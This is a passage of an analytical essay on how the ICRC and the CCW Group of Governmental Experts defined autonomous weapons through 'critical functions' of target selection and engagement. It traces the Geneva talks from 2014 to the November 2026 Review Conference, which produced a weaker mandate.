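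Sari's more fundamental criticism is that selection is a long process, not a single act. In planned NATO operations, each stage of this process discards some candidates. The alliance's political council first approves the kinds of target that staff may consider. Staff then find and research individual candidates, check the intelligence, and have each one validated as a lawful objective. A commander ranks and approves the remaining targets, and just before the strike somebody confirms that the object ahead is the one on the list.

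An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of the targeting process. Before a Harpy takes off, people have decided that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, compiled the library of radar signals, and set how closely a signal must match. Because people choose the category of target and the weapon finds the individual radar, even a Harpy does not, strictly speaking, select its targets without human intervention.

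Sari would keep "select" as a broad term that includes identification, and ask of each weapon which parts of the work people do before activation and which the system does afterwards. This shows differences that a yes-or-no definition hides. The Harpy recognises a radar by its emissions, the same feature that puts it in the target category. Sari contrasts this with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns what types of target look like. If sent to find both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, the hypothetical weapon would classify each object by its appearance, rank the matches and divide its attack among them. Both weapons count as autonomous for the ICRC, but the second does much more of the selection itself.

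The real SPICE-250 also shows how easily the division of target selection between pilot and weapon can change. The pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb. The manufacturer, Rafael, says that users decide, through their own policy and rules of engagement, whether a bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target. Rafael also says that automatic selection of a second target is a possible upgrade.

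Hayir finds the ICRC's wording vague for a different reason: it does not explain what makes a function critical. Hayir counts a function as critical if autonomy in it makes violations of IHL substantially more likely through the way the weapon interacts with its targets. Targeting is therefore critical, but movement and self-maintenance are not. Intelligence functions, such as assessing threats, are critical when they are integral to engaging a target, and cooperation between machines might become critical in future. Hayir takes the four verbs of 2014 as the ICRC's constant position, although the ICRC had reduced them to two by 2015.

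The test explains the choice of functions better than a list of verbs does, but it is a poor basis for a legal definition. Hayir defines autonomous weapons as those whose autonomy in critical functions makes breaking the law more likely. A government that believes its weapon will improve compliance could then argue that the weapon is not autonomous.

Hayir applies the idea to the Kargu, the Turkish loitering munition that the UN panel described in Libya. Its manufacturer, STM, advertises automatic target recognition and tracking but gives conflicting accounts of who orders the strike. STM says on its website that an operator performs it, and its chief executive said the drone attacks only after the operator confirms. But in a promotional video, STM shows an autonomous mode and says a user can enter a target's coordinates, then fire and forget. Hayir concludes that the Kargu is an autonomous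 weapon because it can recognise and engage targets by itself, regardless of what it did in Libya.

Judging the Kargu by what it can do is sensible, and the US directive likewise requires senior review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The evidence that the Kargu meets the ICRC's definition is less convincing. A person who enters coordinates has chosen where the weapon will strike, and Sari points out that weapons that only fly to preset coordinates cannot select targets. The video suggests that the Kargu can complete an attack without further input, but it would meet the definition only if its autonomous mode also uses the recognition software to find a target that nobody has picked.

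### Judgement lost before the launch

The ICRC may draw its line too narrowly if intelligence functions can be critical, as Hayir argues. Software that finds and proposes targets runs long before any weapon is launched. A person then approves the proposal, and the ICRC treats the target as selected by a human. The legal scholar Yasmin Afina objected in a 2024 doctoral thesis that the focus on lethal autonomous weapons is too narrow, since other uses of AI in targeting raise as many legal questions.

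Merel Ekelhof focuses on the whole targeting process rather than on the weapon at the end of it. Ekelhof argues that following military procedure does not guarantee a lawful judgement, because "the law and the procedure are not the same" (quoted in Sari). In some circumstances, a force can formally establish "positive identification" from a single intelligence source that does not reveal whether the object is a lawful target. A person may therefore complete every required step without making the judgement that the ICRC wants to reserve for people.

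Israel's use of the Habsora system in Gaza, also called the Gospel, is the best-known example. The system reportedly combines phone, image and location data to suggest targets to intelligence analysts, and can check that a flagged phone number is at a particular address. The *Guardian* claimed in a December 2023 headline that Israel uses AI "to select bombing targets". In the ICRC's vocabulary, however, the people who approved the strikes selected the targets. A correct match between phone and address doesn't establish whether the building is a military objective or who else is inside, so much depends on what the officer does with the suggestion.

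A 2026 study by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, which Sari cites, raises concerns about automation bias in such systems, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and about the limits of corroboration by algorithm. Sari finds that some tools inform decisions that remain open, while others may leave the operator only to confirm the output. So far, none automates the whole selection process.

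The ICRC has studied decision support as a separate concern, including in a 2024 report with the Geneva Academy. This separation fits its legal argument, which concerns users who do not know the target. An officer who sees a name and an address on the screen knows the target and can ask for more information or refuse.

But a person can have the chance to judge a target without actually judging it. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. Reviewers working at speed reject two of the wrong ones and approve everything else, so the force carries out eight unlawful strikes. An autonomous weapon with the same software would have carried out ten. Under the ICRC's definition, only the second system is autonomous, although the results are nearly the same.

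The ICRC disregards human inputs that make no material difference, so a weapon would still meet its definition if a person only rubber-stamped the targets. The reviewers in the example are a harder case because they changed two outcomes. Widening the definition to include them would bring in much of modern military planning and greatly strengthen the objection that the definition is too broad. Rules on how much time and information a person needs before approving a target would address the problem more directly, and they could apply regardless of which weapon carried out the strike.

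## The approach in the Geneva talks, 2014 to 2026

In September 2026, after twelve years of talks, the CCW states agreed on a detailed description of lethal autonomous weapons. The description is based on what a weapon does when it finds and strikes a target, as the ICRC had urged since 2014. The ICRC deserves only part of the credit, because it attends the talks as an observer without a vote, and the US directive of 2012 already used the words "select and engage". The states did not agree to the main new rules that the ICRC wanted to attach to the description.

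### From a definition to rules

The talks began with three informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At each, the ICRC advised states to focus on critical functions and to learn from weapons already in service, but it did not ask for a ban. A government could therefore discuss critical functions without admitting that anything was wrong with its own weapons.

The GGE took over in 2017, and two years later the CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles that it had drafted. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles do not mention critical functions, but the idea appears in the GGE's 2019 report, where states counted autonomy in the identification, selection or engagement of a target among the essential characteristics of the weapons under discussion. The word "or" caused no problem there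 because the sentence only set the scope of the debate.

In May 2021 the ICRC moved from describing the weapons to proposing law. It recommended that states:

- ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- ban autonomous weapons that target people;
- restrict all the others by type of target (for instance, only military objectives by nature), by duration, area and scale of use, and by situation (for instance, only where there are no civilians), and require human supervision with the means to intervene and switch the weapon off.

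Diplomats call this a two-tier approach because it prohibits some weapons and regulates the rest, which allows a broad definition to coexist with narrow bans. A Phalanx gun meets the definition but would remain lawful under limits that its users mostly observe already. A Harpy would also remain lawful, since military radars are military objectives by nature, and states would argue mainly about how long and how widely it may search. The bans would cover a sentry gun that fires at people without authorisation and a munition that unpredictably alters its own target profile in flight. A munition set to strike lorries would fall under neither ban, but the limit on targets would prohibit that use.

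States were far from agreeing on any such scheme. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists delegations' proposals, which ranged from a binding treaty to no further legal measures. The GGE's report of May 2023 fell short of a treaty. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), it said that states must ensure they meet their legal obligations throughout a weapon's life cycle. The report also advised states to limit, when necessary, the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The ICRC had listed the same limits two years earlier in almost the same words. This is probably the clearest sign of the ICRC's influence on a text that every CCW state accepted, though "when necessary" left each government to judge when the limits apply.

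In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to negotiate a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions, and to finish by 2026.

### The verbs in the rolling text

The CCW states instead gave the GGE until 2026 to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft called the rolling text, which he revised between rounds of talks.

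The July 2024 version, which Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces, covered a weapon system that "after activation, can select and engage a target" without further human involvement. This was very close to the wording the ICRC had submitted to the UN that March. The word "identify" entered the draft later. The Chair removed it in May 2025 and restored it in December, so that the draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target".

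Adding a verb to a list joined by "and" narrows the definition, because a weapon must then perform one more function by itself to count. A government could argue, for example, that a Harpy does not identify targets itself because people compiled its library of radar signatures. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that several observers feared this kind of narrowing. The Chair had tried to prevent it with a new subparagraph, under which a weapon still counts if an operator sets its target parameters, but the observers doubted that this was enough.

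Joining the verbs with "or" would cause the opposite problem, because autonomy in any one function would then be enough. The description would cover a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by the crew that launched it, because the missile completes the engagement by itself, and a gunsight that recognises tanks but leaves the firing to the gunner.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari argues that the choice between "and" and "or" matters less than delegates thought. If people make every decision about selection, the weapon strikes a target they have already chosen, and the result is practically the same if they have positively identified the individual object. Sari therefore recommends dropping "identify" because "select" already covers it. Italy wanted to keep all three verbs and called them "the three critical functions", adopting the ICRC's term but applying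 it to three functions instead of two.

The draft rules followed the ICRC less closely than the description did. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, had two tiers, but the first mostly restated existing law, such as the prohibition of inherently indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would have been a new rule.

| ICRC recommendation, 2021 | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 |
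|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | The same, plus a separate requirement of predictability |
| Ban weapons that target people | Nothing | Nothing |
| Only military objectives by nature | Only "military objects" (advised) | Nothing |
| Limits on duration, area and scale | Advised | Limits on targets and operating parameters |
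| Supervision and deactivation | Timely deactivation or self-destruction (advised) | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |

### Paragraph 25 and the ICRC's two additions

The Chair issued the last rolling text on 5 June 2026 and carried it into the draft report of July, where the description became paragraph 25. It covered one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated" technology, if together they can identify, select and engage a target and the person operating the system does not intervene. Three subparagraphs qualified this:

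- Under A, a weapon still counts if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It does not count if those planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.
- Under B, a weapon still counts if a particular use only injures people or damages objects.
- Under C, states may later change the description or exclude types of weapon.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, released in August 2026, the ICRC called paragraph 25 "a workable and principled definition" and urged states not to weaken or narrow it. It considered the whole draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions.

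One proposed rule would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban, so the rule would plainly cover those mines too. The ICRC warned of the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that armed groups might acquire these weapons and that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

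The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. It presented this limit as a provision from earlier versions of the rolling text. This overstates what the December 2025 version, one of the two it cites, would have excluded, since a bus full of soldiers might well count as a "military object" under that wording.

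On 25 August Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal for a treaty, which they had once hoped would be finished by the end of 2026. They asked states to decide in November to start negotiating it.

### The last session of the GGE

Delegates spent much of the opening day, 31 August, on paragraph 25, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. The Chair suggested writing "specific group of targets" in subparagraph A and called the change only stylistic. Pakistan's delegate asked how this wording would work in practice, because armed forces usually define groups of targets by their characteristics. If all the tanks in a district counted as a specific group, the exclusion in subparagraph A would cancel the rule before it, and the description would cover very little.

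The ICRC also feared that the Chair's wording might not cover a weapon sent after tanks in general. It proposed "group of specific targets", which would require people to have chosen each tank. Switzerland agreed, as did Bangladesh and Colombia that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia accepted the Chair's wording and rejected the ICRC's.

Brazil raised the separate problem that a munition may search for one chosen target for hours or even days while circumstances change. It wanted to exclude a weapon only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland and Panama supported this, and Germany was interested but wanted to study the wording. The amendment follows from the ICRC's concern with what users know, but goes further than the ICRC's definition, which leaves out weapons locked on to a target a person has chosen.

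Russia, the United States, India and China wanted the opening sentence to refer to lethality. Russia proposed "causing death to a person", while the United States and India preferred "with lethal force". China wanted to cover only weapons designed to kill people, and to delete the first half of subparagraph A, which it feared would bring in ordinary missiles. A lethality requirement could exclude weapons such as Phalanx, which shoots mainly at missiles. Panama objected that "lethal" has no basis in IHL, which protects people from injury as well as death and also protects civilian objects.

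On 4 September, shortly before the report was due for adoption, the Chair put on record how states were to read the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, whether the paragraph covers a system depends on what the system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they have chosen only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to strike, the paragraph covers that system.

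This gives the same answers as the American directive of 2023 for the officer who sends a munition along ten kilometres of road. A munition sent against one particular column does not count as an autonomous weapon, although it selects which tank to hit. One sent against a whole class of targets does. The ICRC wanted both to count, but had pressed hardest for the second.

The delegates stopped the clock that afternoon to keep within their mandate, and adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the last changes removed the references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch holds Russia and the United States, among others, responsible. The Chair had already deleted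 a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems because states could not agree on how binding its wording should sound.

The phrase "human judgement and control" was also changed to "control and human judgement". Britain favoured the new order, arguing that people exercise judgement while states apply measures of control to their systems. In the new wording, "human" no longer describes the control, although the ICRC has been asking for human control.

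The ICRC's influence was therefore uneven. States took up its term "critical functions", which also appears in the title of a 2025 paper by the Chair listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Like the ICRC, they also described the weapons without reference to any particular technology. But the verbs were in general use, and many governments had their own reasons for wanting a broad description. France, for instance, wanted one that could evolve with technology. The ICRC had least success with proposals that would have created new law.

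### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that in September 2025, 42 states backed the draft elements as a basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch notes that a year later 76 states wanted to negotiate, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties.

The GGE had recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue. At a preparatory meeting that September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate said that another mandate merely to discuss would solve nothing, while Russia's delegate wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that states should choose their own methods of human control.

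The conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The fullest account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

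A clear majority of states initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said there were no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Both phrases were gone by half past three, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the horizon.

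Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, but attributes specific objections in the final hours only to Russia. ThePrint had reported in March, however, that both countries opposed new binding instruments and considered existing law sufficient.

A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can still produce a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention in 2024. But that committee knew it was drafting a convention, whereas the CCW states have left open whether their instrument will be binding, and any one of them can block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement".

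A majority could still start negotiations without Russia or the United States. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Article 8 of the CCW, under which the Secretary-General must convene a conference on a new protocol if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. The 70 parties that want negotiations would meet that threshold, but a government that supports talks by consensus may not support talks that leave out the main military powers.

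Paragraph 25 remains the only detailed description of these weapons that the CCW states have agreed on. Løvold and ABC News report that the November dispute concerned the mandate and the legal status of the result, and neither mentions a challenge to the description. Delegates will presumably start from it, but it creates no obligations, and subparagraph C allows them to narrow it or exclude whole types of weapon. The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more to the ICRC, because its broad definition depends on two tiers of rules to sort the weapons it covers, and the new mandate guarantees neither tier.
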